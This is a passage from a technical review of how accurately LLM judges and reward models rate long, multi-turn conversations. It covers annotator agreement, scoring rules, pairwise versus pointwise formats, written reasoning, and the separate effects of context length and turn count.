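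A more basic problem is that the reference verdicts come from a model. Gemini wrote the extra training pairs, played the user in the test and chose the winners, so the reward model may have learned Gemini's preferences. Close agreement with a judge is also weak evidence of agreement with people. Suppose a judge matches human preferences on 70% of pairs, and a reward model matches the judge on 80%. The reward model could then match people on anywhere from 50% to 90% of pairs, depending on whether it disagrees with the judge on pairs the judge got right or wrong. The researchers recommend testing on conversations that people have labelled.

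### Human ratings of turns and conversations

Chen and colleagues collected such labels for *InterMT*, their dataset of conversations that mix text and images. Crowdworkers first rated each turn on criteria such as the quality of the text and its fit with what came before. They then rated the whole conversation on criteria such as whether the assistant kept track of the context, helped the user completely and included the crucial steps. Several general-purpose models rated the same material, and their ratings agreed with people's about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations.

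This is direct evidence that models agree with people less when rating whole conversations, but it does not isolate the effect of length. The conversations contain more than five images on average, and the whole-conversation ratings include how well images and text fit together throughout. A judge might follow all the text and still miss that a vase has changed shape between two pictures. The two sets of ratings also use different criteria, and some of the whole-conversation criteria may be harder to apply.

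A judge also cannot always rate a conversation by adding up the ratings of its turns. Chen and colleagues describe conversations in which individual replies received high ratings while the assistant drifted away from what the user wanted and left out key steps. Yet the judges they trained on the human labels learned preferences between turns more easily than preferences between whole conversations. One likely reason is that a label for a whole conversation does not show which replies made the difference.

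### When experts disagree about turns

Labels for individual turns are useful only if people agree on them. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) examined how language models respond to simulated users in suicidal or similar crises. Three licensed clinicians rated 492 assistant replies, turn by turn, as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and as fit to send or not. They also checked final replies against specific criteria, such as naming a crisis line.

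The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the criteria for final replies, kappa was 0.64, with an average agreement of 83.4%. For the turn-by-turn ratings, kappa was only about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send. Rein and colleagues wanted to measure whether replies get worse from one turn to the next, but they withdrew that analysis because the labels could not support it.

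The clinicians may have agreed about most replies despite a kappa of 0.03. Suppose each of them considers 95% of replies safe and 5% unsafe. Two clinicians who assign those labels at random will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), and a kappa of 0.03 then corresponds to agreement of 90.8%. The researchers warn of this effect in their own criteria, where the clinicians agreed on 92.8% of judgements about disclaimers but kappa was only 0.274 because so few replies contained one. A kappa near zero is still discouraging for finding a faulty turn, whatever the raw agreement, because when one clinician marks a reply as unsafe, the others are hardly more likely than usual to mark the same reply.

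The gap between 0.03 and 0.64 also has more than one cause, because the turn-by-turn ratings and the final-reply criteria differ in the kind of question as well as in the turn being rated. Raters can agree more easily on whether a reply names a crisis line than on whether it is "safe". Even among the final-reply criteria, kappa was 0.77 for providing resources but 0.33 for recognising the user's distress. More specific questions might therefore make turn-by-turn labels reliable. RankJudge avoids the problem because its faulty turns are chosen in advance, but the faults are artificial.

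Experts would also have to agree on how to combine the turns into one verdict. Three language models judged whether replies met the clinicians' criteria, normally grading only the final reply. On 41 multi-turn tasks, Rein and colleagues tried giving credit if any reply in the conversation met the criterion. Under this rule, an assistant that gives a crisis number in turn 1 but omits it from its final reply in turn 3 would pass instead of fail. The change altered 202 of 1,500 verdicts, nearly all from "not met" to "met". Agreement with the clinicians fell from 91.2% to 83.2%, but the clinicians had been told to grade the final reply, so the drop does not show which rule is better.

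### Falling scores in longer conversations

Interpreting a drop in scores also requires reliable labels. In MindEval, a 2025 benchmark, language models play therapists to simulated patients, and another language model scores the conversations. Scores are lower at 40 turns than at 20. The therapist models may have got worse, or the judge may have missed good replies in the middle of a long transcript or lowered the score more for a small lapse because there were more turns in which to find one.

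To tell these explanations apart, researchers could have people rate a sample of 20-turn and 40-turn conversations and compare those ratings with the judge's. They could also plant the same flaws in conversations of both lengths and count how many the judge finds. If it finds as many at 40 turns as at 20, the scores probably drop because the assistant's replies get worse.

The data in *DistressBench* allow a small-scale check of the first kind. Models scored 68.5% on multi-turn conversations and 74.2% on single exchanges. The three judges agreed with the clinicians' majority verdicts about as well on the multi-turn tasks (kappa 0.81) as on all the tasks the clinicians labelled (0.82), so worse judging is unlikely to explain the lower scores. The models didn't necessarily deteriorate from turn to turn, though, because the multi-turn tasks may be harder or have more demanding criteria.

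Nearly all of those conversations have only three turns. Rein and colleagues also released 20 conversations of about 40 turns each, in which people tried to draw one model into harmful behaviour and succeeded in 18. Each label covers a whole conversation, so the labels do not show in which turn the model first failed. No LLM judge scored these conversations.

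## Scalar reward models, pairwise judges and pointwise judges compared

A judge that compares two whole conversations has to read both, so its input can be about twice as long as that of a judge comparing two last replies. Suppose a conversation has 20,000 tokens of history and each candidate reply has 500. Leaving aside the judge's instructions, the formats need the following inputs:

| What the judge compares | Format | Tokens per prompt | Prompts | Total tokens | Fits a 32K window |
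|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two last replies | Scalar or pointwise | 20,500 | 2 | 41,000 | Yes |
| Two last replies | Pairwise, both orders | 21,000 | 2 | 42,000 | Yes |
| Two whole conversations | Scalar or pointwise | 20,500 | 2 | 41,000 | Yes |
| Two whole conversations | Pairwise, both orders | 41,000 | 2 | 82,000 | No |

When comparing only last replies, the pairwise prompt is just 500 tokens longer than the scalar one, so the context window is little reason to prefer either format. When comparing whole conversations, a pairwise judge with a 32K window (32,768 tokens) can take two conversations of about 16,000 tokens each, while a scalar model with the same window can take one twice as long. A judge that writes out its reasoning also needs room for that text, and would have more than 11,000 tokens left after reading the two last replies.

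The number of candidates affects the number of tokens read much more. To pick the best of 16 replies, a scalar model reads 16 × 20,500 = 328,000 tokens. A pairwise judge that compares every pair in both orders needs 240 prompts and reads about 5 million tokens. A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons, which take 630,000 tokens if each is run in both orders. Software can often reuse its processing of a shared opening, which reduces the computation needed to reread the same history.

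### GPT-4o against the scalar models

All three scalar models that Ramnath and colleagues tested beat GPT-4o on the 460 pairs in Anthropic's test split. GPT-4o scored 55.7% with the plain prompt, while QRM scored 63.3%, Skywork-Reward 66.3% and INF-ORM 68.7%. But the two-order rule penalised only GPT-4o.

For GPT-4o with the dialog-act prompt, the researchers also report how often the two verdicts split. On the test split, it was right in both orders on 59.8% of pairs and in one order on 15.9%. Averaged over the orders, its accuracy is 59.8 + 15.9/2, or about 67.8%. That is within a point of INF-ORM, the best scalar model, and with 460 pairs a gap of that size means nothing. The same calculation works for the other datasets:

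| Conversations with 4+ turns | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Averaged accuracy | Skywork-Reward | QRM | INF-ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, test part | 59.8 | 15.9 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 63.3 | 68.7 |
| Anthropic, training part | 60.3 | 15.1 | 67.9 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 67.4 |
| WildFeedback | 73.0 | 16.3 | 81.2 | 78.7 | 72.3 | 84.1 |
| Nectar | 76.9 | 10.5 | 82.2 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 77.7 |

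The first four columns of figures and names describe the dialog-act judge, and the last three give each scalar model's accuracy. When the same scoring rule is applied to all of them, the dialog-act judge beats all three scalar models on Nectar, roughly matches the best one on Anthropic's data, and trails only INF-ORM on WildFeedback. The scalar models' apparent advantage in this study therefore depends heavily on the scoring rule.

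The plain judge's averaged accuracy is uncertain because the table of wins, ties and losses omits that judge. Its accuracy on the test set would equal QRM's if its verdicts split on 15.2% of pairs, Skywork-Reward's if they split on 21.2%, and INF-ORM's if they split on 26.0%. If they split as often as the dialog-act judge's, the plain judge would score about 63.7%, level with QRM.

The prompt that asks for an explanation scored 55.9%. Ramnath and colleagues also used it as the last member of a three-prompt jury, which left 5.0% of the test pairs undecided. The explanation prompt's verdicts must have split on those pairs too, so its averaged accuracy is at least 58.4%.

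The scoring rule also exaggerates how much these juries help. On the test split, adding the maxim prompt and then the explanation prompt raises accuracy from 59.8% to 64.1% under the two-order rule, but accuracy averaged over the two orders falls slightly, from 67.8% to 66.6%. The extra prompts settled about 50 split pairs, but more often in favor of the worse reply. On the other three datasets, the jury raises averaged accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 to 7.2 under the two-order rule.

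Some of the pairs that neither the dialog-act prompt nor the maxim prompt settled probably have no clear winner. For these pairs, INF-ORM picked the labelled winner 48% of the time on Anthropic's test split and 55% of the time on Anthropic's training split and on Nectar, which is close to guessing. On WildFeedback it was right about 70% of the time, so GPT-4o seems to have missed real differences there.

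Order sensitivity still matters when accuracy is averaged over both orders, because a comparison that always shows one assistant first may be biased. A developer who shows each pair once, in random order, can expect the averaged accuracy. A developer can also discard the pairs where the judge's two verdicts disagree. On the test split, the dialog-act judge is right on 71.1% of the remaining pairs. A fair comparison with a scalar model would discard the same share of pairs, starting with those whose two scores are closest.

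### Scalar models on Long-RewardBench

Tang and colleagues, who created Long-RewardBench, tested two scalar models with 8 billion parameters, GRM and Skywork-Reward-V2. The two-order rule does not apply here, so it does not distort the comparison with generative judges. The table gives the scalar models' accuracy on pairs before and after the researchers trained them on long inputs, alongside the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, the most accurate generative judge without extra training. The bottom row weights each task by its number of pairs.

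| Task (pairs) | Skywork-V2: before / after | GRM: before / after | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (240) | 64.6 / 74.2 | 55.4 / 51.7 | 56.0 |
| Summaries (200) | 80.5 / 73.5 | 47.5 / 65.0 | 62.0 |
| Following a pattern (160) | 80.6 / 78.8 | 50.6 / 64.4 | 59.6 |
| Safety (140) | 59.3 / 52.1 | 64.3 / 56.4 | 73.8 |
| Citations (100) | 69.0 / 76.0 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 78.3 |
| Code (100) | 72.0 / 74.0 | 62.0 / 56.0 | 51.4 |
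| Mathematics (60) | 83.3 / 78.3 | 68.3 / 63.3 | 70.5 |
| All pairs (1,000) | 71.9 / 72.1 | 56.2 / 58.8 | 62.9 |

Without any long-context training, Skywork-Reward-V2 picks the better reply in 71.9% of pairs, about nine points more than Qwen2.5-72B, which has nine times as many parameters. It also beats all four generative judges that the researchers trained on long inputs, the best of which, Selene-Mini, reaches 63.0%.

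The scalar format does not explain this lead by itself, since GRM is also scalar and scores only 56.2%. Skywork-Critic-8B, a generative judge from the same developer and Llama 3.1 family as the leading model, scores 55.8%, which is 16 points lower. But the two Skywork models differ in training data, so the gap cannot be attributed to format alone. Generative judges are also the only ones that lose points for malformed verdicts.

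Long-context training raised the overall scores by 2.3 points for Skywork-Reward-V2 and 2.9 for GRM. The researchers attribute the small gains partly to strong scalar models having little room for improvement, but GRM had plenty. The overall scores combine the pairs with the ranking items. On pairs alone, Skywork-Reward-V2 gained only 0.2 points, because losses on summaries, safety, pattern-following and mathematics nearly cancelled its improvements on questions and citations.

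Tang and colleagues break these results down by task but not by length, so they cannot show whether scalar models do better at 128K tokens than at 4K. The question-answering results weakly suggest that Skywork-Reward-V2 has trouble with long inputs. It scored 64.6% on this task before the extra training, its second-lowest result, and gained 9.6 points afterwards. About two-thirds of the benchmark's single-document questions are 64K or 128K tokens long, but the questions may also be hard for other reasons.

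### Ranking several replies

The benchmark's Best-of-N task asks a judge to rank two, three or four replies, with 300 items of each size. Tang and colleagues define the score for an item as the share of positions that match the correct ranking:

score = (number of replies in the correct position) / N

If the correct order is a, b, c, d and the judge answers a, b, d, c, it gets half a point because two of the four replies are in the right position. In a random ranking of N replies, each position has a 1/N chance of holding the right one, so guessing scores on average 50% for two replies, 33.3% for three and 25% for four. But the paper lists the random scores as 50%, 16.7% and 4.2%, which are the chances of getting the entire order right (1/N!). Those scores would apply only if a partly correct ranking earned nothing.

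| | Two replies | Three replies | Four replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing, with credit for each position | 50.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Guessing, with credit only for the exact order | 50.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1 | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 27.3 | 18.9 | 11.2 |
| Con-J after long-context training | 37.3 | 23.9 | 18.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 41.0 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| GRM | 55.7 | 33.6 | 24.7 |
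| GRM after long-context training | 64.0 | 35.9 | 23.7 |

Whether GRM and Con-J beat chance depends on the baseline. If only exact orders counted, GRM's 24.7% on four replies would be almost six times the chance rate, and Con-J's 18.3% would be more than four times that rate. With credit for each correctly placed reply, GRM does no better than guessing on three or four replies, and Con-J does worse.

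The published scores show that the researchers gave credit for each reply placed correctly. If they had given credit only for exact orders, every score on the 300 items would be a multiple of one-third of a percentage point and, rounded to one decimal, would end in .0, .3 or .7. The scores for three replies include 14.4, 18.9 and 33.6, which fit steps of one-ninth of a point, or one position out of 900. Skywork-Critic-8B scored 0.1%, which is less than one item out of 300. Averaging three runs could also produce such steps, but then the scores for two replies should show them as well, and all of the two-reply scores except Gemini's fit 300 items scored once.

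The higher baseline also changes how the overall scores compare with random choice. Tang and colleagues put random choice at 37.5% for the whole benchmark, and all four generative judges score above that after training. With credit for each position, random choice scores 43.4%, and only Con-J (43.7%) and Qwen3-8B (43.9%) still beat it. The two scalar models remain above it, at 50.1% and 47.6% before training.

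Skywork-Reward-V2 is right on 71.9% of the pairs but only 41.0% of the two-reply rankings, where the 95% interval is about 35% to 47%. Generative judges may score below chance because they produce malformed rankings, but a scalar model ranks two replies the same way it chooses between them, by comparing their scores. If the replies in the ranking task were only harder to tell apart, its accuracy should fall toward 50%, not below it. The labels may conflict with what the model learned to prefer, or the software may have mishandled some inputs. In either case, the ranking results are poor evidence about which format is better.

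### The same model in two formats

Comparing GPT-4o with INF-ORM changes both the format and the model. Subramanian separated the two by testing each of the 14 decision models with both pairwise and pointwise questions. In the pairwise version, the model chose between replies A and B and gave a probability. He averaged the probabilities over both orders, so a split verdict went to the reply the model favoured more strongly. For example, if a model gives one reply a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and a 35% chance when it comes second, the average is 62.5% and that reply wins. Under this rule, a pairwise judge has the same chance-level accuracy as a scalar model.

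In the pointwise version, each model answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions about one reply at a time. Six questions, such as whether the reply followed the instructions, were the same every time, and Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote three to six more for each prompt. The reply with the higher average score counted as the model's choice.

| Decision model | LLMBar: pairwise / checklist | RewardBench 2: pairwise / checklist |
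|---|---|---|
| DReX-Max | 88.3 / 87.8 | 87.0 / 84.7 |
| d1-ultra | 87.6 / 87.6 | 86.7 / 81.0 |
| Jev 1.14 | 87.4 / 85.2 | 81.7 / 83.0 |
| pplx-flash 1.2 | 75.2 / 85.0 | 64.3 / 77.3 |
| Kev-4B | 71.8 / 81.1 | 57.3 / 71.0 |
| Clef | 64.0 / 81.1 | 73.7 / 81.7 |

LLMBar tests whether judges can recognise the reply that follows an instruction, and *RewardBench 2* tests whether they can find the best of four replies. The checklists helped several of the weaker models a great deal. The five strongest models did about as well with or without them, except pplx-decider, which gained 6.9 points from the checklist on RM-Bench, another set of pairs.

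One reason for the gains is that weak models are sensitive to the order of the replies. On JudgeBench, Kev-4B changed its pairwise verdict on 38.6% of pairs when the replies were swapped, compared with 7.7% to 12.9% for the strongest models. Kev-4B was also less easily misled by length when it judged one reply at a time. On RM-Bench, its pairwise accuracy was 26 points lower when the worse reply was the more elaborate one than when the better reply was. Pointwise scoring roughly halved that gap.

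The checklist also tells the model what to look for, so the format alone does not explain the improvement. With only the six general questions, Kev-4B reached 80.9% on LLMBar and kept nearly all of its gain. On RewardBench 2, the general questions raised its accuracy only from 57.3% to 60.3%, and the questions written for each prompt accounted for the rest of the gain.

These benchmarks consist mostly of short exchanges. In a long conversation, checklist questions could be more useful, but they could also fail in a new way. If the checklist writer noticed the allergy in turn 2 of the dinner conversation, it could ask whether the sauce contains peanuts, and even a weak judge could answer that from the reply alone. If the writer missed the allergy, every candidate would pass the checklist. The writer would need to read the 20,000 tokens of history only once, however many candidates there were.

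Subramanian also gave the decision models a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6 and asked whether each reply's final answer matched it. This raised Kev-4B's score from 66.6% to 88.0% on JudgeBench, where most questions have one correct answer. Picking the best of 16 replies this way, with one reference answer and 16 calls to Jev, cost about half a cent, compared with about eight cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The method did badly when there was no single right answer. On the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, Kev-4B scored only 28% with a reference, compared with 50% with a checklist. Many conversations are closer to that case, because a request such as one for a nut-free noodle sauce has many good answers.

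Tang and colleagues also used pointwise scoring on long material, though not to compare formats. They had several strong models score each reply separately to create training data for their second stage, because they expected the scores to match the explanations better that way. They also used judges to select training examples for other models. A model wrote two answers to each of 4,000 prompts of 32K to 128K tokens, the judge scored both, and they trained the model on the higher-scoring one.

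Llama-3.1-8B's average on LongBench rose from 34.97 to 35.90 when Con-J with long-context training selected its training examples, and fell to 34.56 when the original Con-J selected them. With Qwen3-8B as both judge and trained model, the average rose from 37.81 to 38.01 after selection by the long-context version and fell to 37.54 after selection by the original. The differences are small, but they suggest that pointwise scores from a suitably trained judge contain useful information about replies to long inputs. The experiment did not include pairwise selection for comparison.

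### What written reasoning adds

On short prompts, generative judges are more accurate when they reason in writing before they answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on *RewardBench* with reasoning mode on and off, showing every pair in both orders. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points, from 79.1% to 89.7%, and took 1.82 times the computation. Showing the model seven solved examples instead added only 4.5 points and took more than eight times the original computation.

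The gain from reasoning depended on the task and model size. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning pairs and from 60.1% to 78.8% on difficult chat pairs, but only from 84.2% to 87.7% on safety pairs. A detailed written rubric raised safety accuracy more, to 95.3%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on difficult chat and safety pairs even with reasoning.

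Reasoning also made the verdicts less sensitive to order. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, Jayarao and colleagues found that the 4-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict in both orders 91.3% of the time with reasoning and 83.4% without, so split verdicts fell by about 8 points. If the pairs that were no longer split divided evenly between right and wrong, accuracy under the two-order rule would rise by 4 points even if averaged accuracy did not change. In studies that use the two-order rule, part of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from greater consistency rather than better judgement.

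Newer models show a similar pattern on short prompts. In Subramanian's tests, reasoning raised GPT-5.6's accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1% on JudgeBench but only from 87.8% to 89.6% on LLMBar. Reasoning also raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on JudgeBench from 65.6% to 84.0%, with a median time of 117 seconds per judgement on a laptop. GPT-5.6 gained most in pointwise scoring. When it rated 16 replies from 1 to 100, it gave the top rating to a correct one on 74.4% of prompts without reasoning and 91.2% with it.

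By contrast, GPT-5.6 gained less than a point from reasoning on the 157 Long-RewardBench pairs labelled 8K to 64K. Judges do better on JudgeBench if they work out the correct answer, which reasoning makes easier. On the long pairs, the main difficulty may be finding the relevant passage, or errors in the automatic labels may lower the scores both with and without reasoning. With so few pairs, reasoning could also have a modest benefit that this comparison didn't detect.

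On multi-turn conversations, GPT-4o scored 55.9% with the explanation prompt in Ramnath and colleagues' study and 55.7% without it. The scores may be almost identical because GPT-4o had to answer before explaining, so the explanation could not influence the answer. The prompt therefore does not test reasoning.

The dialog-act and maxim prompts come closer, because they make the judge analyse the material before it chooses. Their effects on Anthropic's test split vary by model:

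| Judge | Plain prompt | Dialog-act prompt | Maxim prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.7 | 59.8 | 49.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.8 | 51.1 | 46.5 |

All these scores follow the two-order rule, so a change in score could reflect a change in order sensitivity rather than in judgement. Both prompts also force the analysis into fixed categories. A judge that has to label 20 messages or check 12 maxims might write mostly about irrelevant details, when it might have focused on the allergy immediately if left to reason freely.

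Reasoning should add relatively little to the compute needed to judge long conversations. If a judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning after a 1,000-token prompt, it doubles the number of tokens processed, but after a 21,000-token prompt it adds less than 5%. Each token does take longer to write than to read, and the added compute would no longer be relatively small if the judge had to write much more to work through a long history.

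These results don't show whether a given model judges long conversations better pairwise or pointwise, or whether reasoning changes the answer. A direct test would run one model on the same long pairs in both formats, with reasoning on and off. It would average pairwise verdicts over both orders of the replies, give half a point for tied pointwise ratings, and report missing verdicts separately. If one format was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the pairs, the test would need about 630 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in accuracy, and Subramanian's sample has 243 long pairs.

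## Whether the loss comes from context length or from the number of turns

Long conversations usually have both more tokens and more turns than short ones, so either could be the cause when a judge does worse on them. If the judge struggles with long inputs, cutting irrelevant text would help. Rewriting the conversation as a single message would help a judge that loses track of what the user asked for and when.

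### An experiment with four conditions

An experimenter could separate the two causes by showing a judge the same preference pairs under four conditions. In the dinner conversation, the pair is the two noodle sauces, and the deciding evidence is the user's remark about her son's allergy. The remark keeps its wording and its place near the start. The user then sends irrelevant filler, either 1,000 tokens of shopping lists or a 30,000-token cookbook, in one message or split across 18. The assistant acknowledges each of the 18 messages with a word or two, and the experimenter trims the filler slightly so that the total number of tokens matches the one-message version.

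Suppose the judge is right on 90% of pairs with few tokens and few turns, and on 70% with many of both. Each row of this table uses invented figures to give a different explanation of the same 20-point loss:

| Invented example | Few tokens, few turns (a) | Many tokens, few turns (b) | Few tokens, many turns (c) | Many tokens, many turns (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only tokens matter | 90 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
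| Only turns matter | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Both matter, independently | 90 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Mostly the combination matters | 90 | 88 | 86 | 70 |

A comparison of ordinary short and long conversations yields only a and d, which are identical in all four rows. With all four figures, one can calculate

main effect of tokens = ((b − a) + (d − c)) / 2

main effect of turns = ((c − a) + (d − b)) / 2

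interaction = (d − c) − (b − a)

In the bottom row, extra tokens lower accuracy by 2 points when there are few turns and by 16 when there are many. The main effect of tokens is therefore −9 points and the interaction is −14. The main effect of turns is −11. Neither main effect describes this judge well, because its accuracy falls only slightly when messages are either long or numerous, but sharply when they are both. In the other three rows, the interaction is zero.

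An interaction takes more data to measure than a main effect. With 400 pairs in each condition and the accuracies in the bottom row, the margin of error is about 7 points for the interaction and half that for each main effect. (Using the same pairs throughout should narrow both.)

Neither Long-RewardBench nor the study by Ramnath and colleagues used the same pairs at every length. Researchers have run more tightly controlled experiments on models that answer questions or write programs, and the results give some idea of what to expect from judges.

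### Adding tokens without adding turns

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened problems while keeping each one in a single message, which is the step from a to b. Each input gave all the information needed to solve the problem, then filler, then the question. The problems were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), short programs (HumanEval), and sums of three numbers from a list of 50. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the information and the question word for word, to check that the models could still find both.

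The models often answered wrongly even when they had retrieved all the relevant text. With essays as filler, at lengths up to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. On the sums, its accuracy fell by 59 points from 96% within the first 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points.

Essays can distract a model, so Du and colleagues also tried blank spaces and then masked tokens, which the model ignores completely when it processes the text. With masking, the model works from exactly the same words as in the short problem, and only the distance between the information and the question grows. The table gives each model's accuracy without filler, followed by the change in percentage points with 30,000 tokens of it:

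| Model and filler | Sums | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, masked | 97.0 (−50.0) | 86.1 (−19.6) | 62.8 (−21.1) | 57.3 (−50.0) |
| Mistral-7B, masked | 66.0 (−34.0) | 64.5 (−15.1) | 53.8 (−11.8) | 34.8 (−7.9) |
| GPT-4o, spaces | 100.0 (0.0) | 87.8 (−7.0) | 82.4 (−1.0) | 68.3 (−3.1) |
| Gemini 2.0, spaces | 100.0 (0.0) | 83.2 (+6.2) | 81.9 (−3.9) | 86.0 (−1.8) |
| Claude Sonnet, spaces | – | 95.3 (−6.0) | 82.2 (−67.6) | 90.2 (−4.8) |

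(The published figures for Claude on the sums are identical to its HumanEval figures, which is probably a misprint.)

The distance between the information and the question does not fully explain the loss. When the researchers put the spaces before the information, so that it stayed next to the question, accuracy at 30,000 tokens still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. They link the losses to training, which does not teach models to handle all positions in a text equally well.

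The larger models lost far less accuracy, except for Claude on MMLU. Its accuracy fell to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably failed to give a readable answer to many questions. Like the near-zero scores of some judges on Long-RewardBench, this drop is weak evidence of how well the model understood the material.

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model copied out the relevant information and then solved the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. A judge could likewise copy out the remark about the allergy and compare the two sauces without the cookbook. That would work only if the judge recognised which remark mattered. The relevant text was easier to identify in the GSM8K problems because it was a single block at the start.

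*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that three more recent models also lost accuracy as inputs grew, on three sets of questions about long texts. The models were Jev, one of the decision models that Subramanian used as a judge, and two generative models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. On LongBench, one of the three sets, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. LongBench has different questions at each length, so a changing mix of tasks could explain part of that fall, as in Long-RewardBench.

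Accuracy also depended on where the evidence appeared. In BABILong, a test that hides facts in long text, the researchers located the sentence that held the answer and divided each text into five equal parts. All three models did worst when the sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%. In a ten-turn conversation, a model would therefore be more likely to miss a remark from turn 5 or 6 than one from turn 1.

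These models were answering questions, but Jev answers by selecting an option, much as a judge selects a reply. Length still hurt its performance, even though it had only a few possible answers. Duan and colleagues also found that written reasoning gave generative models almost no gain on long documents. Similarly, GPT-5.6 gained less than one point from written reasoning when judging long pairs.

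### Spreading a task over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) divided each of 600 complete instructions into small pieces. In one example, a simulated user asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing programs, database queries and summaries, with ten runs per instruction.

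Performance was 39% lower on average when the model received the instruction in pieces, one per turn, than when it received the original instruction. Listing the same pieces in a single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Much of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best runs became only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled. If judges became inconsistent in the same way, judging each pair several times and taking the majority verdict would recover some accuracy.

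The number of turns hardly mattered once there was more than one. In a smaller experiment, the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did worse with two pieces, and splitting the instructions further made little difference. A judge with the same weakness would do about equally well on conversations of four to six turns and on those of seven or more, so the small changes by turn count that Ramnath and colleagues measured don't rule out this weakness.

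Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the user's requirements. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
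| One piece per turn, then all pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs, but GPT-4o still scores 14 points lower than when it receives the same list without the preceding conversation. Some of the loss therefore comes from the conversation history, which includes the model's own earlier attempts at an answer, and not only from having to collect scattered pieces of information.

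*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of dividing a task over several turns separately from the effect of further discussion. It tested eight models on 414 tasks derived from those of Laban and colleagues. Dividing a task lowered accuracy by 36.30 points, from 91.73% to 55.43%. Adding two user messages that asked about one of the requirements without changing it lowered accuracy by another 4.43 points.

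The smaller figure is closer to the effect of turns alone, although the added messages and replies also lengthen the text. The loss varies widely between tasks. Averaging the published results over the eight models gives a loss of 12 points for programs, 4 for calls to software tools, 2 for mathematics and none for database queries. Programs account for about two-thirds of the total loss. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, fell from 88% to 58% on programs but rose from 42% to 46% on database queries.

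The losses grew with more discussion. In a test of four models, four such exchanges, or eight extra user messages, lowered scores by 8.13 points. Scores fell by 20.77 points when the user instead proposed and rejected a change four times. The content of the user's messages therefore matters more than their number.

The study also contains a comparison with four conditions, though it crosses turns with rejected changes instead of tokens:

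| Average accuracy | No change proposed | Change proposed and rejected | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 91.73 | 84.21 | 7.52 |
| Task divided over turns | 55.43 | 47.37 | 8.06 |

A rejected proposal lowers accuracy by almost the same amount in both rows; the two drops differ by only about half a point. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models treat whatever the user mentions as still in effect. The answer contained the rejected content in 59.63% of the errors that appeared only after a rejection.

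Extra turns do not always lower accuracy. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small models 999 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, either immediately or as the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. In one version, the earlier turns were procedural remarks unrelated to the question. As the number of these turns grew, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers rose for all three models, though for two of them it first fell below the ratio for questions asked alone. Qwen2.5, which answered 72% correctly with no earlier turns, had recovered its initial loss by 21 turns.

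As earlier turns pushing towards the wrong answer accumulated, Qwen2.5 became less accurate and chose "I don't know" less often, while Phi-4 became slightly more accurate. Tokens and turns increased together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but it shows that a conversation can grow in both without lowering accuracy. A likely reason is that the final question was complete in itself, whereas in the experiments of Laban and colleagues the model had to combine information from different turns.

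Myung (2026), in *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, likewise found large differences between single-turn and multi-turn versions of a task but no steady fall in performance as turns increased. Nine models kept to a limit of five sentences in 76.4% of single-turn cases and 39.6% of multi-turn cases. Their multi-turn success rate was 40% at 5 turns, 15% at 8 and 25% at 11. Accuracy in choosing the right software tool for a request stayed between 74% and 82% at nearly every length from 6 to 15 turns. The number of tools had a clearer effect, with accuracy of 98% for two tools and 64% for five.

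### How much of this applies to judges

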